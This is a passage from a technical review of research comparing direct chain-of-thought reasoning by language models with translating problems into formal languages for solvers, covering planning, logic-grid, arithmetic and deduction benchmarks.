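Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of updating the lessons. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it rewrote existing entries and 70.0% when it could only add new ones without seeing the old. It did best, at 76.6%, when it kept the original records of past problems and wrote no lessons. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to compress these records. They recommend doing so selectively and keeping the originals, so that a model can recover details a bad summary leaves out.

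## The case for letting capable models reason directly

Most of the large gains from solvers and placeholders came from models that reasoned badly on their own. Codex solved about two thirds of GSM8K with chain of thought, and LLaMa-2-Chat-7B solved only about a third even after training. Current models make few mistakes on such problems, so abstraction can prevent only a few, and it adds a step that can fail.

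Direct reasoning also leaves room for abstraction. A reasoning model can write an equation, state a law or list possible approaches when that seems useful, and drop them if they don't help. A method that always requires an abstraction removes this choice. It also makes a misreading harder to correct. A model that misreads a clue in its chain of thought may later detect that the clues conflict, whereas a solver computes an answer from whatever constraints it receives.

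By the break-even rule, a model that answers 95% of problems correctly on its own gains accuracy from even a perfect solver only if the model translates more than 95% of them correctly or can recover from a bad translation.

### Trips, meetings and calendars

*Reality Check*, by Amonkar and colleagues, tests whether the early gains from solvers hold for reasoning models. It covers four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two models without reasoning training (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B).

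Three of the four tasks were everyday planning problems: finding a free slot in several calendars, meeting as many friends as possible in one day, and planning a trip through several cities. The fourth was solving ZebraLogic's logic grids. The researchers took 100 problems from each task and wrote out the constraints by hand. This let them accept any plan that satisfied every constraint, even if it differed from the reference answer.

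One of the trips lasts 7 days, with 4 days in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn, including a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. Direct flights connect Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn. The stays add up to 9 days, so each day of travel must count for both cities. The traveller is in Madrid on days 1 to 4, in Dublin on days 4 to 6 and in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The problem never states this rule, although the sample answer format hints at it. A model reasoning directly can infer the rule when the days don't add up, while a model that formalises the problem has to see the need for it before the solver starts or after a first program fails.

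Each model produced a direct answer, a Python program and a program that calls Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could rewrite it up to five times. The prompt's one example showed only the answer format, with no worked solution for either approach.

Formalising did worse than direct reasoning in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a task, and in 4 of the 8 pairings for the other models. That makes 16 of 24, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 15. If the two approaches were equally good, formalising would do worse in at least 12 of 16 pairings about 4% of the time. But the pairings are not independent, because all the models worked on the same problems, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 4% figure implies.

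The results also differed by task, which the totals don't show. Formalising consistently did worse than direct reasoning on trip planning, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B did better with it on meeting planning. Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest model, also did better as a formaliser, as one would expect if solvers mainly help weak reasoners.

Python beat Z3 code in 15 of the 24 pairings, even though Z3 is designed for constraints and a Python program usually needs its own search procedure. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models see much more Python in training. The result conflicts with the advice in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* to state the problem for a solver and let it do the search.

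The study arguably underestimates what formalising can do, because its models had neither the explanation of the formal language nor the sample translations that Logic-LM's prompt included. But a user who simply asks a model to write a program is in much the same position as the researchers, so the result is a fair guide to that kind of use.

### Harder problems, wrong constraints and cost

Amonkar and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as problems grow by sorting the problems by their number of constraints, leaving out calendar scheduling because it was too easy. In 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs were less than half as accurate on the most constrained fifth of problems as on the least constrained fifth, even with repairs. This casts doubt on the main advantage people expect from formalising, which is that accuracy should hold up well on larger problems because a solver does the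 searching. The study gives no reason to prefer direct reasoning on large problems, however, because it also deteriorated quickly.

The researchers examined the outputs of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on the trip and meeting tasks to find out what went wrong. Few programs failed to run, and repairs fixed most of those, as well as most of the programs that found no plan. The remaining errors came from programs that ran but returned a wrong plan, so the system had no signal to try again.

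The researchers then read 80 programs by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. Wrongly stated constraints accounted for 95% of Qwen3's errors of meaning. Some were copying mistakes, such as 9:16 for 9:18. In the paper's introduction and conclusion, the researchers blame missing constraints, but these were much less common by this count. Reminding the model to include every constraint would therefore do little, while comparing each line of code with the sentence it represents might catch most of the errors.

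The reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens when they formalised than when they answered directly, except for Qwen3-32B on the logic grids. They would probably save more tokens if they did not so often work out the solution while formalising, a behaviour that *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examines.

A solver can also be too strict for the problem. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares ways of judging whether one legal statement follows from another. Several models were most accurate when they translated the statements into logic and then reasoned over the formulas themselves. When Z3 did the reasoning, it left a substantial share of cases undecided because the formulas did not contain enough information. This result supports translating the statements into logic, but not handing the formulas to a solver. However, the models' conclusions did not always match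 what the logic allowed, so some of their extra correct answers may rest on knowledge or assumptions missing from the formulas.

### Planning with one extra rule

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds a single sentence to familiar planning problems. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to put the blue block on the red one. The model can unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red. The added sentence might require the model to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. The plan then has to include picking up the yellow block and putting it down again.

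The researchers wrote 100 such rules for BlocksWorld and 100 for CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. Each model either planned directly or wrote PDDL for a planning program. Jiang and colleagues gave their models the rules of BlocksWorld in PDDL. In this study, the models also had to write the game's rules, which makes formalising harder.

The table gives accuracy on BlocksWorld, first without the extra rule and then with it. In the last column, the model first wrote PDDL for the ordinary problem and then edited it to add the rule. Models could make up to three attempts to fix PDDL that caused an error.

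| Model | Direct planning | PDDL | PDDL with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% → 59% | 97% → 60% | 97% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% → 54% | 79% → 46% | 75% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92% → 48% | 69% → 42% | 66% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 47% → 8% | 70% → 23% | 60% → 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% → 28% | 29% → 20% | 27% → 24% |

The two rows for DeepSeek-V3.2 come close to isolating the effect of better reasoning. Without the extra rule, switching reasoning on raised the score for direct planning from 47% to 92% and left the score for PDDL almost unchanged, moving it from 70% to 69%. Formalising therefore went from 23 points ahead of direct planning to 23 points behind it.

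The extra rule made both approaches much less accurate, but it also produced the best result for formalising, with Gemini scoring 76% when it edited its PDDL and 59% when it planned directly. Writing the familiar part first and then changing it seems to have helped, though some of the advantage may come from working in stages, since direct planning had no comparable second step. On CoinCollector with the extra rule, Gemini scored 57% with either method, and every other model did better by planning directly.

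The choice of formal language could matter more than whether the model formalises the problem or plans directly. Without the extra rule, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79% of the BlocksWorld problems with PDDL and only 28% with Z3 code, even after repairs. A single poor result for a solver may therefore be due to an unsuitable language.

Huang and colleagues also tested problems with 50 blocks, and the two best direct planners did worse when they formalised them. Without extra rules, Gemini solved 97% directly and 72% through PDDL, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on solved 68% directly and 29% through PDDL. The paper concludes that formalising copes better with larger problems. That holds for the weaker planners, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off, which solved 4% directly and 48% through PDDL.

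Gemini's 97% is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the same model planned correctly no more than 20% of the time once problems reached 30 blocks. The problems may differ in difficulty. In a 50-block example from Huang and colleagues, at least 17 blocks only have to end up on the table, so the plan may be fairly short. The number of blocks is evidently a poor measure of how much planning a problem needs.

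Formalising helped most when the names of blocks and actions were replaced with meaningless labels. On these renamed problems, without extra rules, DeepSeek-R1 solved 24% directly and 78% through PDDL. Qwen2.5-32B solved 4% of the original problems through PDDL and 89% of the renamed ones, so the new descriptions were probably also easier to translate, which may explain part of the advantage. With an extra rule, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15% directly and 20% through PDDL.

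### Deduction over eighteen months

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tracked the progress of direct reasoning on PrOntoQA. They generated 300 true-or-false questions that need one to three steps of deduction. The questions included irrelevant statements, and their premises contradicted everyday knowledge, so a model could not answer from what it already knew. The table gives results for some of the leading models of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025.

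| Model | Question alone | Average tokens written | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83.0% | 2 | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 300 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 1,812 | 91.7% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 891 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 214 | 98.7% |

When GPT-4 received only the question, it usually wrote just "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning without being asked, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 did when given an example. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the progress between 2023 and 2024 to this change. Later models were trained to reason before answering, and the best of them made almost no errors that a solver could correct.

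The same study also has good evidence for solvers. Three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters translated PrOntoQA questions into a standard form, which a conventional program converted into input for the Z3 solver. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models scored between 99.3% and 100%, about the same as the best reasoning models.

In another version, the system ran Z3 on both the question's claim and its negation. Exactly one of the two should contradict the premises. If Z3 gave the same result for both, the translation had to contain an error, so the system asked the model to fix it. With this check and only one worked example, the small models scored 98.3% to 99.7% and used 18% to 24% as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 did on the question alone.

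The comparison doesn't isolate Z3's contribution, because the models with a solver were small and those without one were large. PrOntoQA sentences also follow a simple grammar, which makes them unusually easy to translate. Still, someone with many such questions could save a lot of computation by using a small model with a solver, which would be about as accurate as a large model reasoning directly.

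### An unfairly weak baseline

Some reported gains from abstraction may be overstated because researchers compared it with a weak version of direct reasoning. The usual chain-of-thought baseline includes several worked examples from the dataset, which prompted older models to write out their steps. Newer models do this without examples, and including them may only push the models to imitate a style that suits them less well.

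In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K with three small models. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, and the other two are general-purpose. The last two columns give the best result from prompts with one to sixteen examples.

| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples the model wrote |
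|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Dataset examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. A new method that scored 80% with this model would appear to gain 6 points over the usual baseline, even though the model scores nearly 84% without the method or the examples.

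The effect was much smaller for Qwen. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, a loss of 5 points, but the full results include a score of 87.6%, which reduces the loss to 1 point. Llama improved by 13 points with dataset examples, although telling it to think step by step helped slightly more. All three models did better with examples they had written themselves than with those from the dataset, which supports the explanation that an unfamiliar style is part of the problem.

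How researchers extract answers can distort a baseline even more. Given one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its solutions for a final answer in the dataset's format. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers had Qwen restate each answer as a single number. Qwen had solved most of the problems but written the answers in a form the program did not recognise.

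Pushkin and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which was trained to write a long chain of thought as DeepSeek-R1 was. The PrOntoQA results suggest that a worked example can help or hurt models with that training. It lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.6 points, raised o3's by 3.3 and made no difference to Gemini's. A fair comparison would therefore use the best of several simple prompts as its baseline.

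This objection doesn't apply to the *Reality Check* study, which gave neither approach a worked solution. In a preliminary test on the study's three planning tasks, Amonkar and colleagues found that five worked examples usually did not improve direct reasoning and occasionally made it worse.

### Formalising after the answer

Supporters of solvers can accept all these results and reply that a direct answer carries no guarantee. A user who needs a guarantee may reasonably accept lower accuracy to get it.

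A model can also reach an answer by reasoning in ordinary language, then translate the answer and its justification into a form that a computer can check. This can provide much of the same assurance as formalizing the problem first, without restricting how the model finds the solution. It is not abstraction in the sense used here, because the translation comes after the answer.

Mathematics now offers prominent examples. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, implies that waves that focus very strongly cannot do so for long, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, presents a proof by the company's models. According to a Chinese news report on the announcement, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18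 October and had a version the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order of work. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. These cases show that a model can make a major discovery without formalising it first, but it would take a comparison on the same problems to show whether formalising first would have worked less well.

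Formalising afterwards can also find mistakes that human readers missed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages. Formalisation is also getting faster. Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

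Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that this statement correctly translates the original problem. OpenAI published 372 results on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. For a long proof, though, checking the translation is much less work than checking the argument, because a reader needs to examine only the statement and the definitions it uses.

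The same order of work could help with ordinary problems. Suppose a model answers Mia's bead question directly, gets 35, and then writes an equation for SymPy as a check. If the equation leaves out the blue beads, SymPy returns 70, and the mismatch reveals an error that SymPy alone would not have caught. The check fails only if both methods give the same wrong answer, which is most likely when the model misreads the question the same way both times.

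## Does the gain come from the abstraction or from the delegated calculation?

Most of the early gains from solvers came from two changes made at once: the model wrote the problem more formally, and a program did the calculation. Codex's large lead on GSM8K problems with seven-digit numbers might mean that writing a program helped it choose the right calculations, or only that Python handles large numbers better than Codex does.

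The gain comes from the calculator if models already find the right relations and fail mainly at calculation. Abstraction is then only a way to call the calculator, and a model that calculates well would need neither. If models instead fail mainly at finding the relations, a calculator can't help much, and any gain from abstraction should remain when the model does its own arithmetic.

### Weng's wages in four versions

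Cheng and colleagues separated formulation, which means finding the mathematical relations in a story, from calculation, which means working out the result. In one of their examples, a GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The table shows the four tasks they made from each problem. The last column gives the points that a chain of thought added on GSM8K, averaged over Llama-3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

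| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer | Gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Weng's story | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 |
| Numerical expression | Weng's story | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Symbolic expression | The story with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

A chain of thought helped models almost as much with pure calculation as with the original problem, but much less with turning the problem into expressions. When they had to answer immediately, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters were consistently better at writing the expressions than at calculating them. So if a model gives a wrong number without writing any steps, that is weak evidence that it misunderstood the question.

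The models still made many errors when formulating problems. Llama-3 8B wrote correct symbolic expressions 45.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 76.8% of the time. Using a chain of thought raised Llama's score only to 56.7%.

That last figure is odd, because a chain of thought raised Llama's score on the original problems by 64.8 points. Llama must therefore have solved at least 64.8% of them, more than it could express in symbols. Writing one complete formula is evidently harder than finding the relations one at a time with real numbers. In one problem, red chickens lay x eggs a day, white chickens lay y, there are u more white chickens than red, and the total is z eggs. The number of red chickens is (z − u × y)/(x + y). If x is 3, y is 5, u is 2 and z is 42, a model can subtract the 10 eggs laid by the two extra white chickens, then divide the remaining 32 by 8. Scores on the symbolic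 task probably understate how well models understand such a story.

The result also depends on the length of the calculation. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, such as subtracting 3 from 5, even the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated well, often better than they wrote the expressions. Calculation is harder on GSM8K, where an expression may contain several operations that the model must complete before it writes anything.

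The study has limited implications for solvers because its baseline is an immediate answer, whereas most of the papers that favour solvers compared them with a chain of thought. Writing out the steps already overcomes much of a model's difficulty with calculation, so a calculator should then add far less than 58.7 points.

### Inside a single forward pass

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two skills inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a state at every position. In *activation patching*, researchers copy a state from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

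For example, two stories might both contain the numbers 5 and 3, but in one somebody buys 3 apples and in the other somebody eats 3. The answers are 8 and 2. The researchers copied the state of one layer, at the last position in the text, from the "buys" run into the "eats" run. They measured the effect as

(D after copying − D for "eats") / (D for "buys" − D for "eats")

where D is the model's score for the answer 8 minus its score for the answer 2. An effect of 0 means that copying changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for 8. With invented scores, if D is 6 for "buys", −4 for "eats" and 1 after copying, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5.

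In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, the operation appeared at the last position around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers followed at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. Copying a state from a story about 5 + 3 into one about 11 − 7 at layers 13 and 14 made the answer 18 more likely, because the model now added 11 and 7. From layer 15, the copied state also contained the 5 and the 3, which made 8 more likely.

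The most convincing test used a story with letters in place of numbers, whose answer was x − y. When the researchers copied the model's state from this story into a story where 5 + 3 = 8, the model came to prefer 2, the result of 5 − 3. Since the story with letters contained no numbers, the copied state must have supplied the subtraction rather than the 2. Copying worked almost as well between stories with unrelated wording, and it also worked for multiplication and division. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the operation also came before the calculation.

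This is good evidence that a model can represent an operation separately from the numbers, but only for very simple problems. The stories had one or two operations and numbers no larger than 50. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-operation stories, so the researchers reported results on those only for the Qwen models. With one operation, the abstraction is choosing whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide, which is much easier than finding the formula for the chickens. The method also examines how a model produces a single token, while a chain of thought may contain hundreds.

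These experiments also do not show that writing an abstraction down would help, because a model that already forms the right one internally may gain nothing by stating it.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by testing what models write. They first collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and immediate answers from 110 papers. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Accuracy on all other tasks averaged 56.8% with one and 56.1% without.

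In their own tests on MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This doesn't show whether chain of thought helps with formulating the problem or with calculating, since a model may write an equals sign to do either.

To separate the effects of abstraction and delegated calculation, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan, either a Python program for arithmetic problems or a set of logical statements for deduction. The model then either answered immediately from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter or theorem prover executed the plan.

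For many models and datasets, most of the gain over an immediate answer came from working through the steps of a plan, not from having the plan. In most cases, a tool carried out the steps better than a chain of thought did. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

The comparison between executors is inexact because, on arithmetic problems, the version with an interpreter used PAL's prompts and the others used SatLM's. It also covers only models available in 2024 that were prompted to reason. The advice to use a solver whenever possible has held up less well than the explanation that solvers help mainly by executing steps reliably. If that explanation is right, solvers should help less as models execute their own steps more reliably, and He and Wang's results for GPT-4o fit that prediction.

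### Equations without words

A 2026 experiment seems to contradict this account. Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions from which they had removed all the explanation. They tried three ways of writing the equations, which for Weng's wages are:

- numbers, as in 12/60 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 50 = 10
- symbols, as in v0/v1 = v2 and v2 × v3 = v4
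- descriptive names, as in hourly_rate/minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute

They scored the final answer that the model gave, then ignored it and had a program calculate the answer from the model's equations.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Model's own answer | Answer calculated from its equations |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary solutions | 77.0% | – |
| Equations with numbers | 67.9% | 67.6% |
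| Equations with symbols | 52.5% | 58.9% |
| Equations with descriptive names | 66.4% | 60.5% |

With numbers, exact calculation made almost no difference, so nearly all the wrong answers must have come from wrong equations. This fits well with Chung and Toshniwal's conclusion that the main difficulty is finding the structure of the solution, and that arithmetic is a smaller problem. With symbols, calculating the answer by program gained 6 points, so arithmetic did matter there. With descriptive names, it lost 6 points, which means the model often gave a right answer after writing equations that did not produce it.

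The difference from Cheng and colleagues' result probably arises because their models couldn't write down intermediate results. Those models had to find the value of 12 × (50/60) in a single forward pass, whereas a model trained on numerical equations writes 12/60 = 0.2 and then needs only to calculate 0.2 × 50. Arithmetic is the main obstacle when the model must do all of it in one pass, but a minor one when it can write down each result.

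The experiment also suggests that ordinary language helps with formulation. The paper's estimate of a 17-point drop in accuracy without it comes from comparing the numerical version with a model that had no fine-tuning on these problems. Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions also lowered accuracy, so a fairer estimate of the drop is about 9 points for the numerical version and 24 for the symbolic one.

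Gao and colleagues found something similar when they changed AbstRaL's training. Normally the model writes out each step in words and symbols, and a program then extracts the expression. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write only the expression, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.2% to 70.7%. They suggest that models reason poorly in symbols alone because most of the multi-step reasoning they are trained on is in ordinary language.

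These losses are larger than expected, given that a chain of thought added 6.7 points to symbolic formulation in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Part of the loss may come from the training, because a model that has learned to explain its steps now has to stop. The results consistently show that small models have difficulty writing a bare formula.

### Harder stories

GSM8K stories are short and usually give the quantities plainly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, turned competition problems into stories to make formulation harder. One original problem is about positive whole numbers no greater than 3^6. In the harder of its two rewritten versions, the numbers are the steps that three drones take. The story describes the limit only as a power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000, so the model has to work out that it is 729.

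GPT-5 solved 90.0% of the AIME 2025 problems in their original form, 80.0% as plain stories and 66.7% with the conditions hidden in this way. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the stories, and it classified about 80% as formulation errors. They contrast this with Cheng and colleagues' finding and say that formulation becomes critical once the story is complicated.

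The 80% figure overstates the contrast because it covers only problems that the same model had solved in their original form. The model had already shown it could do the mathematics for these problems, so one would expect most of its remaining errors to be in formulation.

In another test, which avoids this selection, they asked models to write out the bare mathematical problem behind each story without solving it. GPT-5 did so correctly for 81.4% of the stories and solved 82.7% of those, so it also made many errors after formulating the problem correctly.

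The paper calls correct formulation a prerequisite for solving the problem, but the link was weak for GPT-5. Its formulations were correct for 85.6% of the stories it solved, compared with 81.4% of all stories. Some formulations marked wrong may have been right, since the model that judged them agreed with people only slightly more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 also wrote its formulations and solutions in separate answers, so it may have understood a story while solving it but formulated it incorrectly in the other answer.

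Cao and colleagues then tested abstraction without a calculator and found that making formulation a separate step did not improve accuracy, even though formulation was the main obstacle. One language model rewrote each story as a bare problem, and a language model then solved that problem without seeing the story. Qwen3-14B solved 57.7% of the stories directly and 56.2% from its own formulations. Qwen3-8B solved 53.9% directly, 48.9% from its own formulations and 53.4% from Qwen3-14B's. Fine-tuning the models to write formulations lowered accuracy to between 20.8% and 24.6%.

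Smaller models have trouble both with turning word problems into equations and with solving the equations. In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 40 GSM8K problems and 40 from Brazil's university entrance exam, each in words and as equations. Average accuracy was 52.0% in words and 70.5% as equations for GSM8K, and 26.6% and 54.5% for the entrance exam.

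Supplying the equations removed, on average, just under two fifths of these models' errors in each set. The rest remained even with no story to misread, which suggests that the text is not the larger difficulty, although Calais and colleagues conclude that it is. A solver could prevent many of the remaining errors. In one exam problem, the equations are 18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05, and the task is to find 9r. A solver returns 6.30 immediately, while a small model could make a mistake at any of several steps.

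### Keeping the abstraction without the tools

Two experiments removed the tools and kept the abstraction. Gao and colleagues found that without its equation solver, chain-of-abstraction lost its lead on GSM8K but kept about half its lead on SVAMP and MAWPS. AbstRaL lost a point or less when the model did the tools' work itself. At first sight, these results contradict the view that the calculator explains the gain.

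Differences between the test sets explain much of the conflict. SVAMP problems need only one operation, and Cheng and colleagues also found calculation easy there, so a calculator had few errors to correct. On GSM8K, where the calculations are longer, placeholders gave no advantage without the solver. Both studies therefore suggest that a calculator helps more as the calculation gets longer.

The models also differed in their training. Cheng and colleagues tested models as released and measured how much a chain of thought improved each skill. The ablations measured how much accuracy specially trained models kept without tools. Training can improve formulation even if a chain of thought hardly does. The trained models also wrote the solution as separate steps before anything calculated the results, which makes the arithmetic much easier than evaluating a whole expression at once.

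The chain-of-abstraction study also tested a calculator without placeholders. This model, a version of Toolformer fine-tuned on mathematics problems, scored at most about 1 point above ordinary fine-tuning on each of the three test sets. Adding the equation solver to a model that used placeholders raised scores by about 3 to 5 points. For that small model, the calculator helped more when the model had planned all its steps first, so the gain can't be neatly divided between abstraction and calculation.

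CoMAT uses no outside program, so its gains can't come from delegated calculation. Leang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary chain of thought on six of seven test sets across four models. The gains were modest, at about 4.5% on the two sets that the paper highlights.

The two skills may also affect each other. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger numbers made models more likely to choose the wrong steps and to miscalculate. Models often found the correct steps when they tried the same problem again, so the larger numbers seem to have made them less reliable at using a method they already knew. A calculator can't correct a wrong choice of steps, but a placeholder might prevent one by hiding the large number from the model. If only final scores were compared, that benefit of abstraction would look like better arithmetic.

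## Which problems gain from a solver, and what is lost in translation

If solvers help mainly by calculating and searching, they should help most on problems that need a lot of either, and least where the hard part is working out what the text means, because the model still has to do that itself. He and Wang tested GPT-4o on five sets of questions that differ in these respects, and had it answer both by chain of thought and by writing a program for a solver.

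Three of the sets are GSM8K and two variants of it. GSM-Reversed gives the answer to each question and hides one of the starting numbers, which the model has to recover. GSM-Hard has a very large number in each question. The fourth set is ZebraLogic's logic grids. The fifth, EntailmentBank, pairs each science question with a list of short facts, and the model has to find the ones that combine into an answer.

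GPT-4o wrote its programs either in Python, with a library for equations or constraints, or in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. If a program had a syntax error, GPT-4o could try again, up to ten attempts.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Best result with a solver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | −6.9 |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.8% | −2.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% | +8.9 |
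| ZebraLogic, easy puzzles | 77.9% | 96.8% | +18.9 |
| ZebraLogic, hard puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% | +53.2 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | −54.4 |

The GSM8K solver score comes from a prompt without a worked program. Adding one raised the score, but it stayed below chain of thought.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem has a large search space and needs little implicit reasoning (reasoning from what the text leaves unsaid). GSM-Hard is an exception, since it needs no more search than GSM8K, but the solver still gained 9 points because GPT-4o makes mistakes with seven-digit numbers. Heavy calculation is a separate reason to use a solver. It may also explain why *SymCode* (2026), which has models write SymPy code, reports gains of up to 13.6 points on difficult mathematics problems.

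The result for GSM-Reversed is a little surprising, because SatLM had its clearest advantage on problems whose wording doesn't suggest the order of the steps, and these include questions that have to be worked backwards. But GPT-4o can set up and solve a simple equation by itself, so there was little planning left for the solver to do.

### Trial and error in logic grids

In one of the puzzles, GPT-4o's chain of thought missed a necessary deduction. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1 to 3, counting from the left. The person with brown hair lives in house 3, and Peter lives somewhere to the left of the person with blonde hair. GPT-4o correctly worked out that Eric and Peter have the first two houses, but then concluded that Eric must be in house 1 and Peter in house 2. That would put the blonde person in house 3, where the brown-haired person already lives, so the order must be Peter,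 Eric, Arnold.

GPT-4o narrowed a puzzle down to two arrangements and chose one without testing it. A constraint solver would have used *backtracking*, trying the first arrangement, finding the conflict and going back to try the second. He and Wang observed that GPT-4o generally relied on deduction from the clues instead of trial and error, which works on small puzzles but fails on large ones.

The puzzles range from two houses with two features each to six houses with six features, with 40 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o solved 37.5% of the three-by-three puzzles by chain of thought and 87.5% by writing Python. The figures were 12.5% and 75.0% for four-by-four puzzles, and 0% and 12.5% for six-by-six puzzles. The solver raised accuracy at each of these sizes, but accuracy still fell steeply as the puzzles grew.

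Prolog averaged 58.8% across all the puzzles and Python 71.7%, but nearly all the difference came from the Prolog interpreter rather than GPT-4o's translations. Prolog scored zero on eight of the 25 puzzle sizes because its interpreter ran out of stack space, the memory it uses to keep track of unfinished work. On the other 17 sizes, Prolog averaged 86.5% and Python 88.1%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so its 53-point gain on hard puzzles does not carry over to current models. Reasoning models can backtrack in their chains of thought, and those that Amonkar and colleagues tested usually did better when they reasoned directly than when they formalised the problem.

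### Common knowledge that never reaches the program

EntailmentBank includes the question "Which measurement is best expressed in light-years?" and lists 25 facts with it. Among them are that light-years are a unit for measuring distance, that stars are light-years apart, and that "distance moved" measures how far an object moves. Using chain of thought, GPT-4o combined the first two of these three and answered "the distance between stars".

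When it wrote Prolog, GPT-4o turned each sentence into a formal fact. The three relevant ones became:

```
used_for(light_years, measuring_distance).
located_apart(stars, light_years).
measure_of(distance_moved, how_far_object_moves).
```

It then had to define what it means for light-years to be the best unit. In slightly simplified form, its rule was:

```
best_in_light_years(M) :-
    used_for(light_years, measuring_distance),
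    measure_of(M, how_far_object_moves).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and M stands for the measurement to find. The first condition is true whatever M is, so only the second affects the answer. The program returns "distance moved" because it satisfies that condition, which is a valid deduction but the wrong answer.

The fact about stars is in the program, but no rule uses it. A reader knows that if stars are light-years apart, light-years are a good unit for measuring the distance between them. None of the 25 sentences states this, and GPT-4o did not add it. The program also has no term for the distance between stars, so the solver could not have returned the right answer.

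GPT-4o clearly had the missing knowledge, since it used that knowledge in its chain of thought. A solver can use only what the model writes down, whereas a model reasoning in ordinary language can draw on anything it has learned without first listing it.

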